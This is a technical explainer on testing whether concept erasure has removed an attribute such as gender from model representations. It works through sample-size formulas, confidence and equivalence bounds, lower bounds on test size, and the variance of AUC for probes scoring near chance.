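# Sample Sizes Needed to Bound Leftover Concept Predictability After Erasure

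## What does a near-chance probe score show?

Concept erasure methods edit a machine-learning model's internal representations so that a chosen attribute of the input, such as gender, cannot be predicted from them. A representation is the list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a model computes from a text or an image and then works with. Each representation carries many attributes at once, including meaning, style, demographic information and task labels (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026, *MANCE*). The attribute to remove is called the concept, and in the simplest case it has two values. Erasure should remove the concept and leave everything else in place. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for doing this. The first is fairness, since a classifier cannot use gender if it cannot detect it in its input. The second is interpretability, since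 researchers can remove a concept and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

To check whether a concept has been erased, researchers usually train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the edited representations, then score it on held-out examples. If the score is close to chance, they report that the concept is gone. But the score describes only one probe on one set of examples. Its implications for the representation depend on the number of examples and on whether the probe used the representation at all.

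### Gender in short biographies

Much of this literature tests its methods on one dataset, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 English biographies from a public web crawl, covering 28 occupations. The task is to predict a person's occupation from everything after the first sentence, which states it, as in the made-up example "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The biographies are usually written in the third person, so the pronouns supply a gender label. The label is binary, which the dataset's creators call a simplification that erases people who do not fit it.

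Classifiers trained on biographies with first names and pronouns deleted still recognised some occupations more reliably for one gender than for the other, and the gaps followed the existing gender imbalance of each occupation. The remaining text evidently contains information about gender too, and a representation computed from it can retain that information, which is the reason for editing the representation instead of the text.

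An eraser is a function that edits a representation. Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, an eraser that uses a single formula derived from labelled examples. They applied it to the vectors that BERT, an early language model, computes for the biographies. Logistic regression, a probe that adds up the coordinates with learned weights, could then predict gender no better than guessing. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

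LEACE is designed to produce linear guardedness. A representation is linearly guarded if no linear predictor (a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant) achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This must hold for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, including the one logistic regression minimises. Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its mean is the same for every value of the concept, which is much easier to check. For the biographies, the mean representation of the women must equal that of the men. A linear predictor with a convex loss can do no better on the real data than it would if each biography were replaced by the mean for its gender. If the two means are equal, that replacement makes all the biographies identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant.

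A linear classifier can still predict a concept accurately from data that satisfy linear guardedness, because the guarantee covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. For example, a coordinate could equal +1 for 90% of women and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of men and +9 for the rest. Its mean is zero for both groups, so it satisfies linear guardedness, yet the rule "positive means woman" is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its best fit here gives every biography the same score. The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear probes, such as small neural networks.

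### Three samples with three jobs

The procedure uses labelled data to fit the eraser, to train the probe and to test the probe. The standard split of *Bias in Bios* has 258,370 biographies for training, 39,635 for validation and 99,335 for testing. A researcher could fit the eraser on one part of the training biographies, train the probe on another part and keep the test biographies for the final score.

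Mixing these jobs distorts the result, and the direction of the error depends on which samples overlap. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016) explains that a classifier's accuracy on its own training data is too optimistic because the classifier has adapted to those examples. An eraser also adapts to its fitting sample. LEACE makes the class means exactly equal on that sample, so a linear probe trained and scored there performs at chance, even if it could still partly predict gender in new biographies. How much guardedness weakens on new data depends on the size of the fitting sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps all three samples separate. It also splits the data by person, or by patient for medical images, so that two pictures of the same individual never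 end up in different samples.

### Scores and what counts as chance

Plain accuracy is the share of test examples for which the probe gives the right answer. It is easy to misread when one value of the concept is more common. With nine examples of one class for every example of the other, a classifier can reach 90% without learning anything, by always naming the larger class. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues warn about this problem. Every score therefore needs a chance baseline, which is the score reachable without the representation. For plain accuracy, the baseline is the share of examples in the larger class.

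Balanced accuracy avoids the shifting baseline. It is the mean of the probe's accuracy on examples that have the concept and its accuracy on examples that lack it, and its baseline is always 0.5. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) also has a baseline of 0.5, however rare the concept is. It uses the probe's numerical scores instead of its yes-or-no answers, and it is the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it, with ties counting half.

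A probe's advantage is its true score minus the chance baseline. The true score is the score it would get on unlimited new examples from the same source. The advantage is written ε for accuracy and δ for AUC, and an ε of 0.01 is one percentage point. The tolerance is the largest advantage one is willing to leave behind. It has to be fixed before the test, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that the result meets.

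Published descriptions of "chance" can be loose. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe a gender accuracy of around 56% on the biographies as approximately random. That would be a measured advantage of about six points if men and women were equally common in the test set, but only about two if 54% of the biographies were about men. Whether either advantage is small enough depends on the tolerance, and whether either could be luck depends on the size of the test set.

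### Two hundred coin flips

Suppose a probe with no information about gender is tested on 200 biographies, 100 of women and 100 of men, so that each answer is effectively a fair coin flip. It will get 100 right on average, but rarely exactly 100. The standard deviation of the number correct is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7, which is 3.5 percentage points, so scores of 47% or 53% are ordinary.

To claim that a probe found something, a researcher needs a score that guessing would rarely produce. At the conventional 5% significance level, the researcher accepts at most a one-in-twenty risk of reporting a leftover when there is none. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, calculated the thresholds for brain-signal research, where small samples are common. The probability of guessing at least z of n answers correctly is the sum of the binomial probabilities from z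 to n, and the threshold is the score at which that probability drops to the chosen level. For 200 items in two equally common classes, the 5% threshold is a score of 56%, which a probe must exceed with at least 113 correct answers. The threshold rises to 58% at the 1% level and 61% at the 0.1% level. At the 5% level, it is 70% for 20 items and 53.6% for 500. Combrisson and Jerbi also ran standard classifiers on random noise and saw accuracies of 70% or more in small samples.

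Researchers running an erasure test hope to find nothing, and a small test set makes that result easy to get. The risk is missing concept predictability that remains, rather than mistaking luck for a discovery.

If an imperfect eraser leaves a probe with a true accuracy of 53%, the probe will average 106 correct answers on 200 items, but it needs at least 113 for the result to be significant. It reaches 113 about 18% of the time. This is the test's power, the probability that a test detects an effect when the effect exists. In the other 82% of cases, the score is treated as chance and the leftover predictability goes unnoticed. If the true accuracy is 56%, twice as far above chance, the test still misses it slightly more than half the time. The test becomes fairly dependable only at a true accuracy of around 60%, where its power is about 86%.

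### Not detected, or smaller than ε

If a probe's score does not pass the significance threshold, the test has detected no leftover predictability. Claiming that the leftover is below ε requires data that rule out every advantage of ε or more. Researchers often make the second claim with evidence only for the first, and not just in machine learning. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers misreport a non-significant result as "no effect". Halsey points out that a significance test assumes there is no effect, so it cannot also measure how likely that assumption is.

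The second claim requires a confidence bound. A 95% upper confidence bound is calculated from the test result by a method that, over many repetitions with fresh test sets, gives a number at or above the true score at least 95% of the time. If the bound is below the baseline plus the tolerance, the researcher can say that this probe's advantage is smaller than the tolerance. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends a form of it for the life sciences in which researchers state in advance which differences are too small to matter, then test whether the data exclude anything larger in either direction. An erasure check normally needs only the upper side, because the concern is that a probe might score above chance.

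The 200 biographies are too few to meet this standard reliably. Even if the probe scores exactly 50%, the upper bound is about 56%, so the data remain compatible with an advantage of nearly six points. With a tolerance of two points, the bound must fall below 52%, which would require the probe to get 91 or fewer answers right, noticeably worse than guessing. A probe with no information does that only about 11% of the time, so the test would fail to confirm even a perfect erasure in roughly eight cases out of nine. Fixing this requires a larger test set, whose size depends on the tolerance.

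With enough data, a test can detect a leftover and also show that it is small enough to tolerate. On a balanced test set of 100,000 biographies, a score of 51% is more than six standard errors above chance, so there is a leftover. The 95% upper bound is about 51.3%, so at that confidence level the leftover is within a two-point tolerance. Tomek and colleagues give a similar example of a heart-rate difference that is real but too small to matter. A researcher who looked only at significance would call this erasure a failure and the one tested on 200 biographies a success, although the larger test gives much better evidence that the leftover is small.

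### Probes that always give the same answer

More test data help only if the probe uses the representation. A probe that predicts "man" for every biography has plain accuracy equal to the share of men in the test set, balanced accuracy of 50% (the mean of 100% and 0%), and an AUC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. All three scores equal the baseline whatever the size of the test set, and they would on the unedited representations too. On a million balanced biographies, the usual formula would correctly put this probe's advantage below a tenth of a percentage point, but that bound applies only to a probe that ignores its input.

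Repeated scores exactly at the baseline are a reason to look at the probe's answers, because random guessing normally scatters around the baseline. A probe that guesses "woman" at random with probability q on the 200 balanced biographies gets 100 right on average, with a variance of 200q(1 − q). The standard deviation is about 7 for a fair coin (q = 0.5), as in the earlier example, but zero for a probe that always gives the same answer (q = 0 or q = 1).

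Constant probes, which give every example the same score, arise in ordinary work. He et al. applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe trained and scored on the eraser's fitting sample had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for every pair, data split and model. This was inevitable, because the best-fitting logistic regression is constant once the class means are equal. On new photographs, linear probes had average AUCs between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and small neural networks had average AUCs between 0.863 and 0.903. The concept was therefore still highly predictable despite the chance-level score on the fitting sample.

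Plain accuracy can produce the same effect when the classes are unbalanced. Say that 10% of examples have the concept, and that the probe can sort the examples into a group where 20% have it and a larger group where about 6% do. "No" is the more likely answer in both groups, so a probe that maximises accuracy always answers "no" and scores 90%, the baseline. If the first group makes up 30% of the data, the AUC of the same probe's scores is 0.67. The scores contain information that the yes-or-no answers lose, so it helps to report the AUC as well as how many times the probe gave each answer.

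Near-chance accuracy on a probe's own training data is better evidence of erasure than a low test score alone, but it is not conclusive. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained a neural network with five hidden layers on their erased representations and found that its accuracy fell to near chance even on the training data. They took this as a sign of full erasure, since a flexible network can usually memorise its training data. But a network whose training has stalled also ends up near chance on that data, often by giving every input the same answer. Training the same network with the same settings on the unedited representations helps to separate the two explanations. If it cannot predict gender there either, the probe is at fault.

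## How many test examples bound accuracy to within a chosen distance of chance?

About 1.55/ε² test examples are enough to detect or rule out an advantage of ε over chance at the usual error rates, provided that the probe's training is over and half the test examples have the concept. An advantage of one percentage point requires about 15,500 examples, and halving ε quadruples the number. The test examples must also be independent of one another and of the samples used to fit the eraser and train the probe.

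### From the standard error to the sample size

Let p be the probe's true accuracy and n the number of test examples. Each answer is independently right with probability p, so the share of right answers has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2013) uses the same model to plan tests of classifiers that recognise cell types. The variance peaks at 1/(4n) when p = 0.5 and is only 1% smaller at p = 0.55, so the standard error near chance is about 1/(2√n). The standard error is smaller if the probe does better on one class than on the other, in which case the formula overestimates the number of examples needed.

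The first requirement is to limit false alarms. The researcher reports a leftover only when the score exceeds a threshold that guessing exceeds with probability α. Write z_α for the number of standard errors that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability α. The threshold is

0.5 + z_α/(2√n).

For α = 5%, z_α is 1.645.

The second requirement is to catch a real leftover. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.5 + ε and the researcher wants the score to pass the threshold with probability 1 − β. The scores now centre on 0.5 + ε with practically the same standard error, so the threshold must sit z_β standard errors below that centre, at

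0.5 + ε − z_β/(2√n).

For 80% power, β is 20% and z_β is 0.842. Both expressions describe the same threshold. Setting them equal and solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)²/(4ε²).

With these error rates the numerator is 2.487², or 6.18, and a quarter of that is 1.55.

| Advantage ε | True accuracy | Examples for 80% power (1.55/ε²) | Examples for 90% power (2.14/ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 620 | 860 |
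| 0.02 | 52% | 3,900 | 5,400 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 15,500 | 21,400 |
| 0.005 | 50.5% | 62,000 | 86,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 1.55 million | 2.14 million |

Exact binomial probabilities confirm the first row. With 620 examples, the 5% threshold is 331 right answers, and a probe with a true accuracy of 55% reaches it 80% of the time. The same formula gives the minimum detectable advantage, the smallest advantage that a test with n examples can detect with 80% power, as 1.24/√n. For 200 biographies that is 8.8 points, so a test of that size becomes dependable only when the true accuracy approaches 60%.

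The 80% figure is a convention, for which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), a study of statistical power in language research, cites the psychologist Jacob Cohen. One of the paper's examples has the same mathematics as a probe near chance. If 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another, a survey of 100 people gives a significant result more than 80% of the time, and a survey of 25 only about 30% of the time. The example tests for a preference in either direction, so the 5% is split between two sides and 1.96 replaces 1.645. This raises the constant from 1.55 to 1.96, so detecting the 65% preference (ε = 0.15) with 80% power takes 87 people.

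The 4 in the formula comes from the variance of a single answer, which is 1/4 at chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a general version for comparing two language models, which uses the variance of the score difference instead. In Miller's worked example, where that variance is 1/9, detecting a three-point difference with a two-sided test takes 969 questions. Miller also explains that asking a model the same question several times reduces the variance from randomness in its answers, but not the variance from the choice of questions. Repetition doesn't help with a trained probe, which gives the same answer to the same example every time, so only new examples reduce its standard error.

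### Ruling out an advantage of ε

The 95% upper confidence bound is the score plus 1.645 standard errors. For the bound to be below 0.5 + ε, the score must be below 0.5 + ε − z_α/(2√n). If the erasure is perfect, scores centre on 0.5, and 80% of them fall below 0.5 + z_β/(2√n). Setting these two limits equal gives the same equation as before, and so the same n. But α is now the risk of ruling out an advantage that exists, and β is the risk of failing to confirm a perfect erasure.

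With 15,500 test examples, a researcher can report leftover predictability if the probe gets at least 7,853 right (50.66%), and can rule out a one-point advantage over chance if it gets at most 7,802 right (50.34%). A probe with no information scores in the lower range about 80% of the time and in the upper range about 5% of the time. The other 15% of scores fall in between and support neither claim. A probe with a true accuracy of 51% scores in the upper range about 80% of the time and in the lower range about 5% of the time. For a margin of ε, the gap between the thresholds disappears at 2.71/ε² examples, or about 27,100 when ε is one percentage point. With more examples than that, some scores support both claims.

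This one-sided test suits most erasure checks, but a probe that is right 47% of the time carries as much information as one that is right 53% of the time, since anyone who notices can reverse its answers. Ruling out both directions takes two one-sided tests, one against an accuracy of 0.5 + ε or more and one against 0.5 − ε or less, each at the 5% level. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that passing both amounts to having the 90% confidence interval inside the two margins. They work out how many training runs it takes to show that two training methods perform equally well. Their formula carries over to a single probe if 1/4, the variance of one answer, replaces their variance term:

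n = (1.645 + 1.282)²/(4ε²) = 2.14/ε².

The second number is larger than 0.842 because a perfect erasure can now fail the test by scoring too far above or too far below chance, so each side gets half of the permitted 20% chance of failure. A one-sided test with 90% power uses the same number, so the last column of the table applies to both tests.

These figures assume that the erasure is perfect. If it leaves a true advantage of ε₀, the scores centre on 0.5 + ε₀, and the distance to the tolerance shrinks to ε − ε₀. The one-sided test then needs 1.55/(ε − ε₀)² examples. For a tolerance of one point, a leftover of a quarter of a point raises the requirement from 15,500 to 27,500, half a point raises it to 62,000, and nine tenths of a point raises it to 1.55 million. If the leftover equals the tolerance, the test passes only 5% of the time, as intended, however many examples there are. Planning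 for ε₀ = 0 gives the smallest defensible test set, so a researcher who expects imperfect erasure should either collect more examples or accept a looser tolerance.

An erasure check needs more test examples than it takes to make the confidence interval narrow enough. Beleites and colleagues size test sets by the precision of the estimate, since they want to measure how well a classifier performs, and conclude that 75 to 100 samples are usually enough for a good but imperfect one. For an erasure check with a tolerance of one point, setting 1.645/(2√n) equal to 0.01 gives about 6,800 examples. The upper bound is then one point above the score, so it falls below 51% only when the score falls below 50%. For a perfectly erased concept, that happens half the time. Raising the chance of success to 80% takes about 8,700 more examples.

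The two-sided test does even worse at this size. Knopov and Shvai note that no result can pass both one-sided tests when the margin is 1.645 standard errors or less, so with 6,800 examples even a score of exactly 50% barely passes. They encountered this problem in Knopov's earlier comparison of two training methods, where the equivalence test failed with two runs per method and a margin of 0.01 in AUC. In simulations with the observed variance, the test had about a 3% chance of succeeding, and reaching 80% would have taken about 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

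### Exact bounds and Hoeffding's inequality

The bounds so far use a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the binomial itself. It is the largest true accuracy at which the probability of scoring no higher than the observed score is at least 5%. For 100 correct answers out of 200, it is 56.0%, compared with 55.8% from the normal approximation. With 15,500 examples and a score of 50%, both methods give 50.66%.

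Approximation errors can matter in smaller samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, and they find the exact Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary. But their simulated accuracies ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and the normal approximation is worst near the ends, where the estimated standard error shrinks towards zero. It works best for large samples and accuracies near 50%, such as a probe near chance tested on thousands of examples. The exact interval is only slightly wider in that case, so anyone who wants guaranteed coverage can use it.

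Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool in learning theory, gives a simpler guarantee. It limits the probability that the score falls t or more below the true accuracy to at most exp(−2nt²), for every n and every true accuracy. Setting this to 5% gives a margin of √(ln 20/(2n)), or 1.22/√n, where the normal approximation has 0.82/√n. For 100 right answers out of 200, the upper bound becomes 58.7%. If the researcher uses the inequality for both error rates, the required number is

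n = (√ln 20 + √ln 5)²/(2ε²) = 4.50/ε²,

or 45,000 examples for one point, almost three times the number from the normal approximation. Much of that excess comes from using the inequality to predict the test's power as well as to compute the bound. A researcher who reports Hoeffding bounds on 27,000 examples will in practice confirm a perfect erasure to within one point about 80% of the time. The inequality holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1, and right-or-wrong answers have a known distribution that it does not exploit.

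Sharper inequalities of the same family help little here. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, is always at least as tight as Hoeffding's. It is much tighter when the observed error rate is close to zero. Around 50% the two bounds are nearly identical, because the divergence between accuracies of 0.5 and 0.5 + ε is almost exactly 2ε², the same term that appears in Hoeffding's exponent.

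### Why no other test avoids the square law

Another analysis of the same answers, even one that uses their order, can reduce the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. The proof treats the problem as telling two coins apart.

Let P be the probability distribution of the n right-or-wrong answers when the probe is at chance, and Q their distribution when its accuracy is 0.5 + ε. A test is any rule that gives each possible sequence of answers one of two verdicts, "chance" or "leftover". A sequence with the verdict "leftover" adds its probability under P to the false alarms, and a sequence with the verdict "chance" adds its probability under Q to the misses. Every sequence therefore contributes at least the smaller of its two probabilities to the total error:

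α + β ≥ Σ min(P, Q).

The sum on the right measures how much the two distributions overlap, and it doesn't depend on the rule.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality puts a floor under the overlap. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P, Q), which is the average of ln(P/Q) over sequences drawn from P. The inequality is

Σ min(P, Q) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P, Q)),

and its proof is short. For each sequence, the smaller probability times the larger one equals PQ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ √(PQ))² is at most Σ min(P, Q) times Σ max(P, Q), and the last sum cannot exceed 2. So the overlap is at least half of (Σ √(PQ))². But Σ √(PQ) is also the average under P of √(Q/P), which is the exponential of ½ ln(Q/P). An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so Σ √(PQ) is at least exp(−½ KL(P, Q)). Squaring and halving gives the inequality.

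It remains to compute the divergence. At chance, half the answers are right and half are wrong, so one example contributes

½ ln(0.5/(0.5 + ε)) + ½ ln(0.5/(0.5 − ε)) = ½ ln(1/(1 − 4ε²)) ≈ 2ε².

The contributions of n independent examples add up to about 2nε². With α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, the two inequalities combine to 0.25 ≥ ½ exp(−2nε²). Taking logarithms gives 2nε² ≥ ln 2, so n must be at least about 0.35/ε². For an advantage of one percentage point, no analysis of the right and wrong answers can reach these error rates with fewer than about 3,500 examples. The same minimum applies to ruling out an advantage, which swaps the two error rates.

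There is a wide gap between 0.35 and 1.55. Garivier's (2023) lecture slides on the two-coin problem, *Information tools for analyzing tests*, give a second argument that narrows it. Reducing a long sequence to a single verdict cannot increase the divergence. The verdict "leftover" has a probability of 80% under Q and 5% under P, and the divergence between those two verdict distributions is 1.91. Since 2nε² must be at least that large, n must be at least 0.95/ε². The rest of the gap comes from looseness in the argument, because the count that led to 1.55/ε² is already the best test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at a given α reports a leftover when the ratio Q/P is high enough, and for these coins that ratio depends only on the number of right answers.

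*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends this kind of result to any two distributions and to unequal error rates of up to one in eight. Its formula is correct up to a constant factor and uses other measures of the difference between distributions, from the Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon families. For two nearly fair coins, these measures also shrink with ε².

Stopping early can save examples on average. In a sequential test, the researcher checks the count after every answer and stops once the evidence suffices, using thresholds wide enough to allow for all the checks. Garivier shows that, as the permitted error rate approaches zero, such a test needs on average about a quarter as many examples as a fixed-size test. *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin* (2020) covers the case where the size of the bias is unknown beforehand. Its expected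 number of flips is proportional to (ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε², where δ is the permitted error rate. Both expected counts still have ε² in the denominator.

### Experience from language-model evaluation

Most research on test-set size in machine learning concerns comparisons between two models. Card and colleagues examined GLUE, then the standard benchmark for language understanding, and estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each of its test sets could detect with 80% power. This was 1.6 points on MRPC, a paraphrase task with 1,725 test examples, and 1.0 point on SST-2, a sentiment task with 1,821. The average improvement that papers claimed was 0.6 points on both tasks. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements in 14 papers came from adequately powered comparisons.

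A near-chance probe needs more data than those comparisons did. On 1,821 examples its minimum detectable advantage is 2.9 points, nearly three times the figure for the sentiment task. The sentiment comparison could detect a smaller difference because the best model was right 97% of the time, so its correctness varied little between examples, and because the two models in a comparison mostly agree on which examples they get right. Neither reason applies to a single probe at 50%. Even the largest GLUE test set, with 390,965 question pairs, could rule out only leftovers of 0.2 points or more. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, and an erasure check with 1,000 examples would have a minimum detectable advantage of 3.9 points.

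Card and colleagues also warn that significant results from small test sets exaggerate the effect. In the example of the 200 biographies, a probe with a true accuracy of 53% produces a significant result only if it scores at least 56.5%, which more than doubles its real advantage over chance. In their paper on *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit for comparing language systems, Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) point out that any real difference, however small, becomes significant on a large enough dataset. They also found that power analysis is rare in the field.

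Several recent evaluations report the smallest effect their tests could reliably detect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) studies what happens to stored memories when a different language model reads them. It compared methods on 172 items and found no significant difference. In one comparison, the observed difference was 0.009, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting one 3.7 times smaller would take roughly 3.7² times as many items, in line with the paper's estimate of 10 to 15 times. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much the wording of a prompt changes the verdicts of language models that act as judges. In three of its four tasks, about half of the individual results had a minimum detectable effect larger than the reported effect, so those small estimates are not evidence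 that the true effects are small.

Researchers are also starting to use equivalence tests with a margin fixed beforehand. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* applied them to the probabilities that language models assign to answers. It compared three pairs of settings on 198 difficult science questions, with a margin of 0.015 in the Brier score, which measures the squared error of such probabilities. All three results were inconclusive. The paper attributes this to the limited precision of a 198-question test and does not take it as evidence that the settings agree.

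More elaborate statistics can sometimes replace additional data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, fits regression models that account for each question's difficulty to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It finds that this quantifies uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. The approach relies on many models answering the same questions. An erasure check with one probe and one answer per example lacks that structure, so the formula above is still the relevant one.

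### How small should the tolerance be?

The sample size depends far more on ε than on any choice of test. Switching from the plain binomial count to Hoeffding's inequality multiplies n by three, while tightening ε from two percentage points to half a point multiplies it by sixteen. The choice of ε should reflect the harm that leftover predictability of that size could do, which depends heavily on how many records about the same person an observer can combine.

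Suppose an observer has k records from one person, each with an erased representation, and lets the probe predict the person's gender from every one of them. The observer then goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the number of right answers averages k(0.5 + ε) and has a standard deviation of about √k/2. The mean exceeds half of k by kε, which is 2ε√k standard deviations, so the majority is right with probability of about

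Φ(2ε√k),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x. With an advantage of one point, a single record gives 51%. A hundred records give 58%, a thousand give 74%, and ten thousand give 98%. An erasure that looks almost perfect on individual texts may thus protect a prolific writer very little.

The same formula can set the tolerance ε. To keep the accuracy of a majority vote over k records at or below 55%, 2ε√k must not exceed 0.126, so ε must not exceed 0.063/√k. Substituting this limit into n ≈ 1.55/ε² gives n ≈ 390 × k, or about 390 test examples for every record an observer might pool. With 100 records per person, the tolerance is 0.63 points and the test needs about 39,000 examples. With 1,000 records, the tolerance is 0.2 points and the test needs about 390,000.

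Independence is a strong assumption, and it often makes the leftover predictability look more dangerous than it is. A probe may be wrong about someone for a lasting reason, such as an unusual writing style, and repeat the mistake on every record. If the probe's accuracy varies from person to person with a mean of 51% and a standard deviation of five points, the correlation between its answers on two records of the same person is only 0.01. Yet a vote over 1,000 records is then right about 58% of the time, compared with 74% under independence, and further records add almost nothing. Researchers who have several records per person can measure the vote's accuracy directly. If a system receives only one text per person, records can't be pooled, and a tolerance of one or two points may be reasonable.

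Knopov and Shvai also justify their margin by its consequences. One of the two training methods they compared was more complicated to implement and tune, and they judged that a gain below 0.01 in AUC would not justify the extra work. They stress that the margin reflects their view of practical importance, not what the experiment can detect. By contrast, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which tested whether small neural networks outperform linear probes, set its margin at twice a tolerance derived from its own measurements. That makes the choice reproducible but does not establish whether a difference of that size would matter in practice.

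Not every study sets its margin in advance. *JudgeSense* chose its threshold of 0.02 after seeing the results for the first judge, and discloses this so that readers can give the threshold less weight.

When the test set already exists and nobody has chosen a tolerance, the researcher can report the upper bound itself, which for a near-chance probe is the observed advantage plus 0.82/√n. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, does this with more than eleven thousand paired trials. It reports the tightest margin around chance that the data support, so no threshold has to be chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such margins, but calls them exclusion bounds and does not use them to declare equivalence. One of its bounds, ±0.427, was too wide to rule out effects of practical importance, so the paper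 classifies that result as inconclusive.

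## Does AUC, or another statistic, need fewer examples?

AUC usually needs fewer examples than accuracy to detect the same leftover predictability, and about a third fewer if the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width. This is because AUC uses the numerical scores, which accuracy reduces to yes or no. For some score distributions, AUC has no such advantage. If the leftover predictability comes from a few examples that the probe identifies with high confidence, analysing those predictions separately can cut the number of examples needed by a factor of thirty.

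### The variance of AUC at chance

Suppose the test set has m examples with the concept (positives) and n without it (negatives), for a total of N = m + n. The measured AUC is the share of the mn positive–negative pairs where the positive scores higher. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) showed that this share is the same quantity as the Wilcoxon rank statistic, which statisticians had studied for decades.

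For a probe with no information, each pair is a fair coin flip with variance 1/4. But pairs that share an example are not independent, because a positive that happens to get a high score wins against most of the negatives at once. It wins against two given negatives if it has the highest of three scores, which happens with probability 1/3. Two independent flips would both succeed with probability 1/4, so the covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Pairs that share a negative have the same covariance, and pairs with no example in common have none. Each pair shares its positive with n − 1 other pairs and its negative with m − 1, which gives

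Var(AUC) = [1/4 + (n − 1)/12 + (m − 1)/12]/(mn) = (m + n + 1)/(12mn).

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* entry gives the variance of the number of winning pairs as mn(m + n + 1)/12, and dividing by (mn)² leads to the same formula. If positives are rare, the variance is close to 1/(12m), so it depends far more on the number of positives than on the size of the test set.

With equal classes, m and n are both N/2 and the variance is about 1/(3N). The standard error is therefore 0.577/√N, compared with 0.5/√N for accuracy. The two requirements from the accuracy calculation, few false alarms and few misses, now give

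N = (z_α + z_β)²/(3δ²) = 2.06/δ²

at the 5% level and 80% power. An AUC advantage of 0.02 takes about 5,200 examples, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about 20,600. The minimum detectable advantage is 1.44/√N, or 0.10 for the 200 biographies. As with accuracy, the same N suffices to rule out an advantage of δ with 80% probability when the erasure is perfect.

### Scores away from chance

The chance formula assumes that positives and negatives have identical score distributions. If they differ, 1/3 is no longer the right probability for pairs that share an example. Let A be the true AUC, Q₁ the probability that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. The variance is then

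Var(AUC) = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(mn).

Hanley and McNeil simplified the formula by approximating Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact for exponentially distributed scores. Both equal 1/3 when A is 0.5, so at chance the formula reduces to the simpler formula given earlier. The linear probes that He and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs had average AUCs of up to 0.554, where the variance is about 1% below its value at chance, so the simpler formula is good enough for planning a check near chance. At an AUC of 0.9, which their small neural networks roughly reached, the variance is less than a third of its value at chance.

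A reported confidence bound should not depend on an assumed score shape, and the method of DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) avoids that assumption. It is the default in Stata's *roctab* command. For each positive, the method computes the share of negatives that it outranks, and for each negative, the share of positives that outrank it, with ties counting half. These shares are known as placement values. If S₁² is their variance among the positives and S₀² their variance among the negatives, then

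Var(AUC) ≈ S₁²/m + S₀²/n.

*Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* points out that this calculation needs no special software. If the scores contain no information, the placement values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 1/12, which again gives the chance formula.

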